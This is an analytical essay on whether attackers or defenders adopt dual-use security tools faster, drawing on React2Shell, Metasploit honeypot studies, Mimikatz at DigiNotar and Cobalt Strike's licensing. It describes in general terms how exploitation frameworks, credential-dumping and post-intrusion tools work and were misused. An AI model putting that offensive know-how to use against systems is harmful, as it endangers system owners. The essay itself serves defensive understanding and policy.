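# Who adopts dual-use security tools faster, attackers or defenders?

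## What is being compared and how it can be measured

People who protect computer systems and people who break into them use much of the same software. A program that checks whether a server has a known weakness returns the same result whether the owner or an attacker runs it. Security specialists call such programs dual-use tools, and for more than two decades they have argued about whether publishing them helps attackers or defenders more. They now also argue about AI models that find and exploit weaknesses with little human help.

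Three kinds of tool come up repeatedly. One is the exploitation framework, a collection of ready-made attacks with one set of controls. The user picks a weakness, names a target and runs the attack. The best known is Metasploit, which the programmer HD Moore released in 2003. Rapid7, in *Open Source Communities*, describes it as a framework for penetration testing, meaning attacks that an organization orders against itself. A company's testers use a framework to learn which of their servers can be broken into, and intruders use it to attack other people's servers.

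A scanner sends probes to many machines and records which ones answer and what software they are running. Defenders use scanners to find machines that still need patching, and attackers use them to find machines to attack.

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for it to crash. A crash often points to a flaw, which the program's makers can repair or an attacker can keep secret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of FFmpeg, a widely used video library that researchers have tested with millions of random video files.

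The offensive and defensive uses are sometimes opposites. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, lists offensive abilities beside their defensive counterparts and, for example, pairs staying hidden after a break-in with detecting the intruder.

### One vulnerability, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported one to Meta in React, the company's software for building web pages. The flaw was in the part of React that runs on servers, and it let anyone on the internet take over a server with a single specially built request. If attackers had already been using it, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that is attacked before the software's maker releases a patch (a repair).

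On 3 December, Meta's React team and Vercel, the company behind a popular framework built on React, jointly announced the flaw and released patches. Most people call it React2Shell, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-55182. CVE numbers help people make sure they are talking about the same flaw.

People then rushed to get exploit code, which is any program that uses a vulnerability, from a harmless demonstration to a finished attack. Within a day, Davidson (2025) warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many of the circulating demonstrations were not genuine, because they worked only if a site's developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. A working demonstration began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, and Davidson published his own several hours later.

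Time to exploit is the number of days from the patch to the first known exploitation in the wild, meaning against real victims. It is negative if the attack came first, and some studies count from disclosure instead. For React2Shell it is zero or two days, depending on whose observations are used. According to the security site Assured (2025), several groups linked to China were attacking within hours of the patch. The security company Kaspersky registered its first attempts two days after the patch, on 5 December, on its honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. Strictly speaking, an attempt on a decoy only suggests that exploitation in the wild is under way. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) also reports 5 December as the first day, with no attack traffic before it. Its data come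 from a network telescope, a block of unused internet addresses on which researchers in Bengaluru record whatever traffic arrives.

The next week, CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* reported that half of the exposed vulnerable installations still had no patch. By then the US agency CISA had added the flaw to its known-exploited catalog, a public list of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation in real attacks. Patch lag is the time from a patch's release to its installation on the systems that need it, and the half-life is the time it takes to fix half of the vulnerable systems. Here the half-life was about a week.

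CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, reduces such histories to six events. The maker learns of the flaw, the maker has a fix ready, users install the fix, the public learns of the flaw, exploit code becomes public, and attacks begin. Six events could occur in 720 orders, but nobody can fix an unknown flaw or install a fix that does not exist. With those rules and two simplifying assumptions, CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* arrives at 70 possible orders and ranks them from 1 (worst) to 62 (best), with some ties. The worst begins with attacks and ends with installation. In the best, users install the fix before the public learns of the flaw. React2Shell scores 40 or 46, depending on whether the attacks or the public exploit code came first. That is a fairly high score for a flaw with more than 50 confirmed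 victims in its second week. The scale gives credit for the maker's head start, but it also treats installation as one event, when in practice thousands of organizations install the fix on different days.

### Three groups of defenders

"Defenders" covers several groups whose speeds need to be measured separately. A table in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* shows who does what at each stage. The software's maker checks the report and prepares the patch. The organization that runs the software appears only near the end, when it receives the advisory, prioritizes the fix against others, and installs it. The table has no column for security companies, although they provide the first protection for many organizations.

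Software makers can respond very quickly, as React's did when they released a patch four days after receiving a report. Security companies, which sell filters, antivirus software and monitoring, can respond even faster if they are warned. Davidson credits the React and Vercel teams with briefing firewall and hosting companies in advance, so that some customers were protected from the moment of publication. Security companies also benefit from scale. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that when one defender detects a technique, the others can receive the detection as an automatic update, and that defenders can also study the tools attackers share, including Metasploit.

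The organizations that run the software are the slow group. Many test a patch before installing it, for good reason, and some never install it. In 1996 a researcher disclosed a flaw in phf, a small program that came with web servers, and a correction was available within weeks. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, found that reported intrusions through the flaw took off only six months later, after someone had automated the attack, and continued until November 1998. In March 2026 Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) counted more than 227,000 installations of Microsoft's web server that were too old to receive even the company's paid extended security updates. Shadowserver is a nonprofit that scans the internet daily for defensive purposes and tells owners what it finds, but it cannot install updates for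 them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors also struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check the tools' reliability, while attackers face no such constraint.

### First use, share of use and protection

First use is the earliest recorded use of a tool by one side after its release. It is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. In the case of React2Shell, attackers and defenders began using scanners at nearly the same time. The security firm Assetnote had released a scanner by 4 December, though Davidson noted that it flagged some servers that hosting companies were already shielding. According to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, attackers in the first wave relied heavily on publicly available and commercial tools to find vulnerable servers.

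Share of use is the fraction of a tool's total use that comes from each side, and choosing a unit to measure it is difficult. Singh and colleagues counted 735 source addresses that sent React2Shell attacks to their main telescope in December 2025. One of them made 169,301 connections, and a single address put Bulgaria fourth among countries of origin, with 6.7% of the traffic. Counting victims is also unreliable because several attackers can hit the same one. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which this happened within a short time. Published exploit code is a worse measure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public code as a measure of supply and exploitation as a measure of use, and finds the two only loosely linked. Attackers never use many of the flaws that have public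 code, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

A tool provides protection once defenders' use of it has made deployed systems harder to attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of how to release AI models, separates three moments that discussions of release tend to treat as one. These are getting the tool, being able to use it effectively, and finishing the deployment of whatever it helped to build, and protection begins only at the third.

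An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 1,000 companies each run one server with the same flaw, and somebody publishes a scanner that detects it. Within a week, 900 companies have used the scanner. Scanning doesn't fix the flaw, and by day 20 only 800 servers have been patched, compared with 700 if there had been no scanner. That day, a criminal gang that is slow to adopt new tools uses the scanner for the first time. It checks all 1,000 servers in an afternoon and breaks into the 200 that are still unpatched. It would have found 20 of them by hand.

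| Situation on day 20 | Servers without the patch | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| No public scanner; the gang searches by hand | 300 | 20 |
| Public scanner | 200 | 200 |
| No public scanner; the gang has a private one | 300 | 300 |

The defenders were about two weeks faster and outnumbered the attackers 900 to one. The scanner led to 100 extra repairs, but break-ins still rose from 20 to 200. To keep break-ins at 20, the companies would have had to fix 980 of the 1,000 servers before the gang arrived. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes this asymmetry, in which the defender has to find every flaw because an attacker can use any that remain.

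The verdict changes in the last row only because of what the attackers would have done without the public tool. Each side's use of the tool is the same as before, but if the gang already had its own scanner, it would have broken into all 300 open servers anyway, so publication prevented 100 break-ins.

Commey's model has a general formula for this. Suppose one side would obtain an equivalent tool by other means at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and having the tool is worth $q$ to that side. Public release then adds

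$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the side can expect to have after $t$ years, which is the tool's worth multiplied by the chance that the side would still be without one. Take attackers who would need five years on average to find a substitute ($\lambda = 0.2$) and defenders who would need eight months ($\lambda = 1.5$), and let the tool be worth 1 to each. After a year, release has added 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders, although both got the tool on the same day. If the rates are swapped, so are the gains. The numbers are illustrative, and for real tools nobody has good estimates of $\lambda$.

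The example treats a break-in as a full breach, but an intruder often still has several defenses to get past, and any of them may raise the alarm. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models that situation and finds that the chance of at least one full breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect an intruder relative to how fast the intruder advances. A small improvement in that ratio can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Speed therefore matters, but the date somebody downloaded a tool is a poor guide to how fast a working defense detects intruders.

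### The claim that both sides benefit equally

Rapid7 (2012), which develops Metasploit, called open-source attack tools "a big equalizer", in contrast to collections of exploits that vendors sell only to chosen customers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarizes a similar case for open AI models, which is that broad access lets more people audit systems and find flaws together, but it argues that such models favor attackers. Carlini and colleagues write that most older tools, such as fuzzers, have helped defenders more than attackers. They expect the same from AI eventually, though attackers could benefit more in the short term.

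"Equal benefit" can mean almost anything unless it is split into parts that evidence could contradict:

1. Both sides get the tool at the same time.
2. Both sides take it up at the same speed.
3. Both sides gain equally from it, in the sense that the break-ins it makes possible and the break-ins it prevents cancel out.

Equal access is the only item on the list that open publication comes close to guaranteeing. Anyone can download an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters are public, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that in practice only people with enough computing power can run one. A restricted release deliberately makes access unequal by giving a tool to chosen users before the public or instead of it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a current example. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026),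 OpenAI has described extending it to thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software.

The two sides did not adopt a tool equally fast if one led by more than the error in the recorded dates, which can be large for exploitation. Attackers can easily be slower than one group of defenders and faster than another, so they have to be compared separately with software makers, security companies and the organizations that run the software. An exact tie in benefit would be a coincidence in any single case, so the useful test of equal benefit is whether the cases tend to favor the same side. If fuzzers helped defenders more, that counts against equal benefit as much as a tool that mainly helped criminals would.

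### What the record leaves out

Successful secret attacks are, almost by definition, missing from the record. Arbaugh and his co-authors noted that most organizations do not want to report a break-in, and that experienced intruders know how to cover their tracks. Evidence sometimes turns up later, as in a 2012 study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Recorded first-use dates therefore tend to make attackers look slower than they were.

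Private use, by contrast, makes defenders look slower to adopt tools than they are. A bank that runs Metasploit against its own network every week leaves no public trace, while a criminal who tries it on a honeypot leaves a dated record. Restricted tools are even harder to judge from outside because, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out, people who cannot run a model cannot easily check how many of its findings are real or how good its patches are.

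Protection is the least documented of all. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public data on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% but a patch for 15.7%. Only the organization itself knows when it installed a patch, so estimates of patch lag have to come from outside scans or from companies that can see inside their customers' networks.

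Any measurement also has to account for attacks that would have happened without the public tool. Moore defended Metasploit in Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012) by arguing that criminals already had tools for launching attacks and did not use his. That may have been true of some. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* reports that incident responders often find top-tier groups using public tools, and that nobody can be sure whether those groups set aside tools of their own or never had any. In the invented example, the number of break-ins without the public scanner could be 20 or 300, depending on whether the attackers had other tools.

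## Metasploit: new exploits tried within a day of release

Metasploit began on the defenders' side. In 2003 HD Moore worked on the penetration-testing team of a small security firm, which relied on other people's published exploit code. Most of that code was useless for paid work. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that a typical exploit contained a fixed memory address that suited only one version of the target. Its author rarely noted how much room the flaw left for the attacker's own code or which characters the target would reject, so a tester whose target differed slightly had to work all of this out again. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Metasploit* adds that researchers wrote exploits in whatever language they liked, and that changing what an exploit did after it got in meant editing its source code.

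### What the framework packaged

Moore responded by splitting an attack into parts that fit together. An exploit module takes control of a program through one particular flaw. A payload is the code that runs next, for instance to give the user a command line on the machine. The target settings hold the details, such as memory addresses, that differ between versions of the vulnerable software.

*An Introduction to Metasploit Project for the Penetration Tester* (Greenwood, 2005) reports that Metasploit had 51 exploits and 68 payloads by March 2005. Its developers had to write and maintain only those 119 parts to get 3,468 possible pairs, although many of the pairs don't work. For example, a Windows payload is no use on a Solaris server.

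Fisher (2005), in *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits*, describes how a user picked an exploit from a list, selected the target's version of Windows, chose a payload, entered the target's address and clicked to launch the attack. Users no longer had to write machine code or look up memory addresses. They still had to find a vulnerable machine, which a scanner could help with, and know which payload suited it. Metasploit also had a command-line version, so anyone who could write a short script could run one exploit against thousands of addresses.

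Metasploit was free, while similar products already on the market, such as Core Impact and Canvas, had to be bought, but it took a while to catch on. Moore's *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0* (2003) announced it on a mailing list for penetration testers on 6 October 2003, and by his later account most of the replies were scathing. The first version had 11 exploits. Hachman's *Open-Source Exploit Tool* (2004) reported on a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in July 2004, when there were 35. Much of the audience had apparently never heard of the tool, but one researcher there already worried that it would be used by "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's attack programs without understanding them. By January 2008, according to the Metasploit Project's *Metasploit unleashes version 3.1* (2008), it had 265 exploits that worked over a network.

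Moore was already arguing that attackers had their own tools, as he did again in 2012. He told Fisher that most modules were based on public exploit code, and that in a few cases the project had published the first public exploit for a flaw and then learned that underground groups had long had one. If attackers generally had exploits before Metasploit did, releasing a module should barely affect attack traffic.

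### Four years of honeypot records

In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for traces of these attacks in almost four years of data from Leurré.com, a project that ran identical honeypots at about 50 sites in 30 countries. At each site, software imitated three computers. It answered and recorded every packet, but an intruder could not really break in. The project had sorted the traffic into about 150,000 groups of source addresses that had behaved in nearly the same way toward a site, presumably because they were running the same tool.

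To recognize Metasploit attacks, the researchers set up a laboratory copy of a honeypot site and wrote a script that launched every module in version 2.7 at it, with every payload, against one, two or all three of the imitation computers. They left out modules that wait for a victim to connect, because these send nothing. They reduced each of the about 4,000 recordings to a signature made up of the ports contacted (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections), the number of machines attacked, and the number of packets sent to each. They ignored timing and order, which depend on how an attacker automates the attack.

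About 19,000 of the 150,000 groups matched a signature, which was far too many. One exploit alone matched 3,287 groups, and most of those were probably other tools that contacted the same port in a similar way. So the researchers filtered by date. For each group they looked up the day on which the matching module first appeared in Metasploit, and kept the group only if it passed two tests:

1. The honeypots had never seen the group until three days before the release, or its traffic on some day within five days of the release was unusually high (more than two standard deviations above its average for the surrounding two months).
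2. The group's busiest day in the whole record fell within five days of the release.

Only 700 groups remained. Their combined activity rose the day before a module's release, peaked the day after it, and was largely over by the end of the second day. The sources were in 72 countries, with the largest share, 21%, in the United States, and they attacked sites all over the world. Even on the peak day, no more than 250 addresses were attacking, counting all the modules together.

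Two looser searches produced similar bursts. The first also included activity around later releases of the framework, because publicity for a new version might revive the use of old modules. It added about 1,300 groups, with a peak a day before release that a single old module caused. Almost 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, had attacked two sites, in France and Luxembourg. The second search included groups that first appeared within two days of a release, whatever they did afterwards, and found 80 more.

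### Were they amateurs?

The honeypots recorded a burst of activity that was over almost as soon as it began. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected a slower pattern, typical of script kiddies. These amateurs hear about new tools from each other, so their use of a tool should build up over several days as word spreads, then decline over days or weeks. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that the users followed new releases closely and probably controlled networks of hijacked computers, which would let them try a new module on the whole internet at once.

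Leurré.com's honeypots covered about 150 of roughly four billion internet addresses, so an attack on a chosen company would almost never reach one of them. The attacks they recorded were therefore most likely part of very broad sweeps. For the same reason, the study could not detect targeted use of Metasploit by criminals or testers.

The rest of the argument is weaker than it looks because the filter partly determines the result. It kept only groups whose busiest day was close to a release, so those groups were bound to show a burst then. A module that attackers began using heavily six months later would have failed the second test. The search for groups that first appeared around a release avoids this problem, but it relies on only 80 groups.

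Some groups would also have passed by luck. If a group's busiest day fell at random in the four years, it would land in the 11-day window around a release about 0.75% of the time, which comes to about 140 of the 19,000 groups. The study found 700, so luck is a poor explanation for the main result. Luck is a much better explanation for the 1,300 groups added by a search that allowed up to seven later release dates, since by the same arithmetic as many as 960 could have matched by chance. The best evidence against luck is that activity was concentrated in about four of the 11 days, whereas lucky matches would be spread evenly across the window.

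Even so, the traffic may not have come from Metasploit. Developers tend to write modules for flaws that are in the news, and other people publish exploit code for the same flaws in the same week. Any other program that sent a similar number of packets to the same port would match the signature. The activity on the day before release fits this explanation well. It also fits the paper's interpretation that some exploits were in use before Metasploit published them, as Moore had said.

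A honeypot also cannot record why somebody sent a packet. A researcher running a new module across the internet to count vulnerable machines, or a security company testing its products, would have left the same trace as a criminal. An amateur who tried the module on random addresses for one evening and then lost interest would also fit the curve. The spread over 72 countries makes it unlikely that a few researchers account for most of the traffic, but the study cannot separate the groups of users. Because the decoys could not be broken into, it also has no record of what the attackers would have done next.

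The study therefore supports the conclusion that some people tried new modules on the whole internet within about a day, but it doesn't show that Metasploit dominated attacks. The three searches together found about 2,080 groups, or 1.4% of those in the database.

According to "HD Moore's Law", a popular saying in the security trade, the power of casual attackers grows as fast as Metasploit does. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) attributes the saying to Josh Corman, who formulated it in 2011. It is a rule of thumb that nobody derived from data.

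### What defenders did with it

Nobody has measured defensive use of Metasploit the way the honeypots measured attacks. The available user counts mix attackers and defenders. Moore (2005) reported in *Metasploit Framework Usage Stats* that about 30,000 sites had fetched updates in the previous year. The update server logged each user's address, software version and sometimes operating system, but not what the user was doing.

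The remaining evidence is a set of dated examples, starting with penetration testing, the purpose for which Moore built Metasploit. Greenwood's paper, written for a security certification 17 months after the first release, shows how an ordinary defender might use the tool. He scanned a Windows machine in a test network, and the scanner reported a possible vulnerability. Because scanners raise false alarms, he then ran the matching exploit to check whether the vulnerability was real. Running it again after a repair would show whether the patch had worked. Greenwood also recommended running exploits against intrusion-detection systems to see whether they noticed. His tests took place in a laboratory, so they are evidence that the method was known but little evidence of how many organizations used it.

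Stronger evidence of demand came in October 2009, when Rapid7 bought the project. Volunteers had run it until then, and in Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009) Moore admitted that the last stable release was almost a year old. Rapid7 hired full-time developers, promised to keep the code open, and planned to use the team's research in the vulnerability scanner it sold. A year later it was selling editions of Metasploit that logged every action in a test and wrote the report. Criminals have little use for an audit log, so some defenders were paying for Metasploit by then. But all the editions shared the same exploits, which attackers could still download free. In Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*, Moore said that the number of exploit modules had almost doubled in that year and that the addresses fetching updates had risen from 22,000 to 120,000 a month.

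The best-dated defensive use is in detection. In June 2005 Veritas, a maker of backup software, announced a flaw in its Backup Exec program together with a patch. The sequence was as follows:

| Date (2005) | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 22 June | Flaw and patch announced |
| Friday 24 June | Exploit code becomes public |
| Saturday 25 June | Scanning for the program's port rises in the evening |
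| Monday 27 June | Detection rules for the Metasploit version appear; almost 8,000 addresses are scanning |

Enterprise Storage Forum's *US-CERT* quotes the security firm iDefense for the Friday date, and the CERT Coordination Center's *VERITAS Backup Exec Remote Agent fails to properly validate authentication requests* (2005) gives the Saturday date. The rules were for Snort, a free program that searches network traffic for known attacks, and Ullrich passed them on to readers of the SANS Institute's daily security bulletin in *Port 10000; ssh brute forcing; yet another bagle?*. They matched the data that the Metasploit module sent, so the published exploit gave defenders a pattern to detect. The rules arrived about two days after the scanning began.

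The count of 8,000 addresses comes from the security company Symantec. According to CRN's *Veritas Software Under Attack*, Symantec's honeypot then caught the program responsible, Toxbot, which hijacks computers and uses them to attack others. Toxbot is the kind of user that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier inferred from their curves. It is unknown whether Toxbot's author copied the Metasploit module, because other versions of the exploit were also circulating.

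Defenders responded faster to a second Backup Exec flaw in August. Bakos (2005), in *Veritas Backup Exec 0-day; POC code available for multiple updated MS vulns*, reported the new exploit and included a draft detection rule in the same bulletin. Scanning had already increased by then, but it targeted the same port as in June, so some of it may have been aimed at the older flaw. By 15 August Symantec, which now owned Veritas, had released patches and updated four of its security products to detect the attack (Naraine, 2005, *Symantec Urges Veritas Backup Exec Users to Patch*).

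Security companies could even be ready when a module came out. BlueKeep was a flaw in the remote-access service of older versions of Windows. Microsoft patched it on 14 May 2019, and Metasploit released a module for it on 6 September. According to Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019), the company had a detection for the module in early September. Crashes of the service rose from 10 to 100 a day, starting on the day of the release. This looks like the day-one burst in the honeypot study, though the count would also include testers who crashed their own machines. Researchers' honeypots began to crash only on 23 October, 47 days after the release, because of attackers who were installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

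The module's design probably explains some of the delay. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) warned that users had to enter the target's details by hand, including its memory layout, and that a wrong entry would crash the machine. The exploit therefore still required skill that Metasploit usually made unnecessary. Attackers had plenty of time to learn, however, because many systems remained unprotected. Microsoft's detection protected only customers of its security product, and on the day the module was released, 115 days after the patch, scans still found just over a million vulnerable systems exposed to the internet.

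## Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike: tools for use after a break-in

An exploit usually gets an intruder into one computer, which rarely holds what the intruder wants. The intruder still has to collect passwords, use them to log in to other machines, and keep a connection open to each. Penetration testers have to do the same to show a client how much damage a break-in could cause, so they have written tools for it. Attackers have obtained two of the best known: Mimikatz, which anyone could download, and Cobalt Strike, which its makers sold only to customers they had checked.

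### Mimikatz at DigiNotar

Mimikatz reads passwords and equivalent secrets from a Windows computer's memory. Windows keeps them there so that people don't have to type a password every time they open a shared folder. An intruder needs administrator rights on the machine first. If somebody with wider rights has logged in to it, the intruder can take over that person's account, move to another machine and do the same there. *Mimikatz*, by CIS, a US nonprofit that helps state and local governments with break-ins, describes a typical case. An intruder entered a local government's network through a hacked supplier, took passwords with Mimikatz, and used them to gain administrator accounts and spread.

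The French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz. According to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*, he found in 2011 that WDigest, a Windows login component, left passwords readable in memory. Microsoft dismissed his report, and he responded by putting Mimikatz online, at first without its source code. The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, from December 2019, says he published the source only after a secret service had stolen it from him at a security conference in Russia. If so, at least one government had the code before the public did.

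The first known hostile use of Mimikatz came in 2011, the year of its release. On 17 June an intruder got into the web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital documents browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Traces of Mimikatz on an internal server date from 20 June. The intruder went on to issue at least 531 false certificates. In August somebody used one of them, for Google's sites, to spy on people who were mostly in Iran, and by 20 September DigiNotar was bankrupt. The month in which Delpy released Mimikatz is uncertain, but even if it was January, attackers were using the tool within 170 days.

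CIO counts this as use by a state, which fits the choice of victims, but the evidence is mixed. The intruder left a phrase in a script on one of DigiNotar's servers, and the same phrase had turned up after a break-in that March at Comodo, another certificate company. A self-described lone Iranian hacker had claimed the Comodo attack.

It is also unclear how much Mimikatz contributed. The intruder had PwDump, a similar tool, on the same internal server three days earlier, and used a third password tool, Cain & Abel, elsewhere. One administrator's password was weak enough for anyone to work out from the scrambled copy the intruder had taken. Still, the intruder seems to have valued Mimikatz. The intruder first reached the protected network that held the certificate servers on the evening of 1 July, and a copy of Mimikatz arrived on the first server 78 seconds after the earliest trace of the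 intrusion there. Within two hours the intruder was acting as an administrator of all the certificate servers.

### Eleven years to a default setting

Microsoft's main responses to Mimikatz came in stages. First it stopped WDigest from keeping readable passwords in new versions of Windows. It also added LSA protection, which prevents other programs from reading the memory of the part of Windows that handles logins, even if they have administrator rights. Credential Guard goes further by moving the secrets into an environment isolated from the running operating system. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* says malicious software with administrator rights can't extract secrets from there, but warns that persistent attackers will probably shift to other techniques.

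| Date | Event | Time since the DigiNotar traces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2011 | Intruder has Mimikatz at DigiNotar | – |
| October 2013 | Windows 8.1 stops keeping readable WDigest passwords by default and offers LSA protection as an option | 2 years 4 months |
| May 2014 | An update lets administrators of older versions switch off the readable passwords | 2 years 11 months |
| July 2015 | Credential Guard becomes an option in Windows 10 Enterprise | 4 years 1 month |
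| September 2022 | Windows 11 version 22H2 turns on Credential Guard and LSA protection by default | 11 years 3 months |
| November 2024 | Windows Server 2025 turns on Credential Guard by default | 13 years 4 months |

Credential Guard first appeared in Windows 10 Enterprise and Windows Server 2016, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Windows Credential Guard*. Poulsen, writing for Microsoft, lists both protections as defaults in version 22H2.

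Microsoft took about four years to build and ship Credential Guard, then left it off by default for another seven, so almost two-thirds of the delay came after it had a working defense. On servers, the feature remained optional for eight years. While it was optional, an organization was protected only if it had suitable hardware and the right edition of Windows, and someone there knew about the feature and decided to risk breaking older software that depended on the old way of logging in.

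The default applies only to machines that meet the hardware requirements, and it doesn't cover older versions of Windows. Microsoft notes that an administrator's explicit setting overrides the default.

In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) credits Mimikatz with prompting first the technology behind LSA protection and then Credential Guard. The order of events fits this account, as does the fact that PwDump and other password tools were already circulating in 2011 without having pushed Microsoft to isolate the secrets. Nobody outside Microsoft can say when it would have acted without Mimikatz, but a defender who gives the tool credit also has to count what attackers did with it in the meantime.

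Security companies moved sooner. According to *Misconceptions*, many defensive products could strongly counter Mimikatz by December 2019. Delpy may have helped them through a default setting. Mimikatz can forge the digital tickets that Windows networks accept as proof of identity, and its forgeries are valid for ten years unless the user changes the setting. No normal ticket lasts that long, so defenders can catch careless users by looking for long-lived tickets.

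### What Cobalt Strike's vetting achieved

Raphael Mudge, the founder of Strategic Cyber, developed Cobalt Strike for penetration testers, according to Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers*. Its central component is Beacon, a small program that the operator plants on a computer after breaking in. Beacon contacts the operator's control server and carries out the commands it receives. Because the connection starts inside the victim's network, it gets past firewalls that would block a connection from outside.

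The company verified its buyers and, according to *Misconceptions*, refused to sell abroad. Some AI companies now rely on similar vetting for models that can hack, so it matters how this control failed. Attackers got cracked copies with the license check removed. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love 'grey hat' tools*, Heppner found Beacon in attacks with two ransomware families, MegaCortex and Snatch, in 2019. By then, scriptjunkie considered the sales restrictions almost trivial to get around.

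The best count of use comes from the intelligence company Recorded Future, which scans the internet for control servers by looking for traces of each tool's server software. Its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* covers more than 10,000 servers found that year, running over 80 families of software. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* gives the largest counts as 1,441 servers for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit. These two tools, which their makers intended for testers, therefore ran on about a quarter of the servers in a report on malicious infrastructure.

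Some of those servers belonged to testers. Amazon hosted more control servers than any other provider, 471, of which 167 ran Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future thinks that authorized testing explains most of the Cobalt Strike and Metasploit servers on large, reputable US hosting services. But it also cites the firms PwC and BlackBerry, which found cracked or trial versions in most of the Cobalt Strike deployments where they could examine the planted program. A testing company with paying clients has little reason to use a cracked copy, so attackers probably ran most of these deployments. The trial copies suggest that attackers also got the tool through the maker's own evaluation program.

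The count of 1,441 is also too low, because it covers only servers with recognizable default settings, such as the certificate that comes with the software. Recorded Future found another 393 servers that common detection methods missed and assumed there were more.

The license may at least have limited copying. Heppner, whose company Sophos sells antivirus software, found elements of Metasploit in 73% of the 2019 incidents that involved this kind of tool, while Cobalt Strike came third. He suggests other toolmakers found Cobalt Strike harder to build on because its code wasn't open. His figures count detections on customers' machines, including programs that borrow parts of Metasploit, so they don't conflict with the server counts. They also include both testing and crime, and Heppner warns that a spike in detections often means testers are at work.

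Vetting therefore failed to keep Cobalt Strike from attackers, but it may have kept parts of it from being built into other people's tools. In late 2020, Recorded Future reported that the source code had also leaked.

### Why Beacon declined

The security company Mandiant recorded a steep fall in attackers' use of Beacon in *M-Trends 2026*, its annual report on the break-ins it investigates. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Beacon had been the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row. It appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 and in 2% in 2025. It still ranked fourth, which means that attackers now use a great many different programs. Mandiant began tracking 714 new malware families in 2025 alone.

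Better detection is the obvious explanation, and there is some evidence that it improved early. In 2020 more than 55% of the control servers that Recorded Future found were on nobody else's public list. In 2021, according to Recorded Future's *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report*, only 25% were, and its average head start over other sources had shrunk from 61 days to 35. Other defenders were evidently finding the servers, and finding them faster. (The company also changed what it tracked from year to year, so part of the difference may come from that.)

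But the same 2021 report found attackers still relying on Cobalt Strike, with hardly any move to newer frameworks. The company had expected something like this the year before, arguing that spies have little motivation to develop new tools while their targets can't defend against the published ones. A list of control servers protects a bank only once the bank has software that checks its traffic against the list. On this reading, the decline began when enough ordinary victims could detect Beacon, which would mean that detection did protect them, though late.

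BI.ZONE's *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024) reports that 12% of the attacks in its data involved penetration testing tools, and that attackers were replacing popular tools with obscure ones. Its example is Havoc, a free framework that corporate security products were worse at detecting because fewer people used it. Good detection of Cobalt Strike would be expected to cause such a switch, so the detection and switching explanations support each other. Mandiant also describes groups that use only the software already in the victim's network, with no framework, and imitate its administrators.

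The effect of legal action is harder to assess. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, the company that now owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order against servers that ran cracked copies. In June 2024 an international police operation got hosting companies to take down almost 600 addresses, a large number beside the 1,441 servers of 2020, which must have slowed some criminals down. But both events fall between Mandiant's two figures, so those figures can't show how much of the drop came before the legal action. Legal pressure also pushes attackers toward free alternatives, just as detection does. There is slight evidence that legal action wasn't the only cause of the drop. BI.ZONE, a Russian company that mainly sees attacks on Russia and its neighbors, found attackers abandoning the popular tools there too, although a US court order should matter less in that region.

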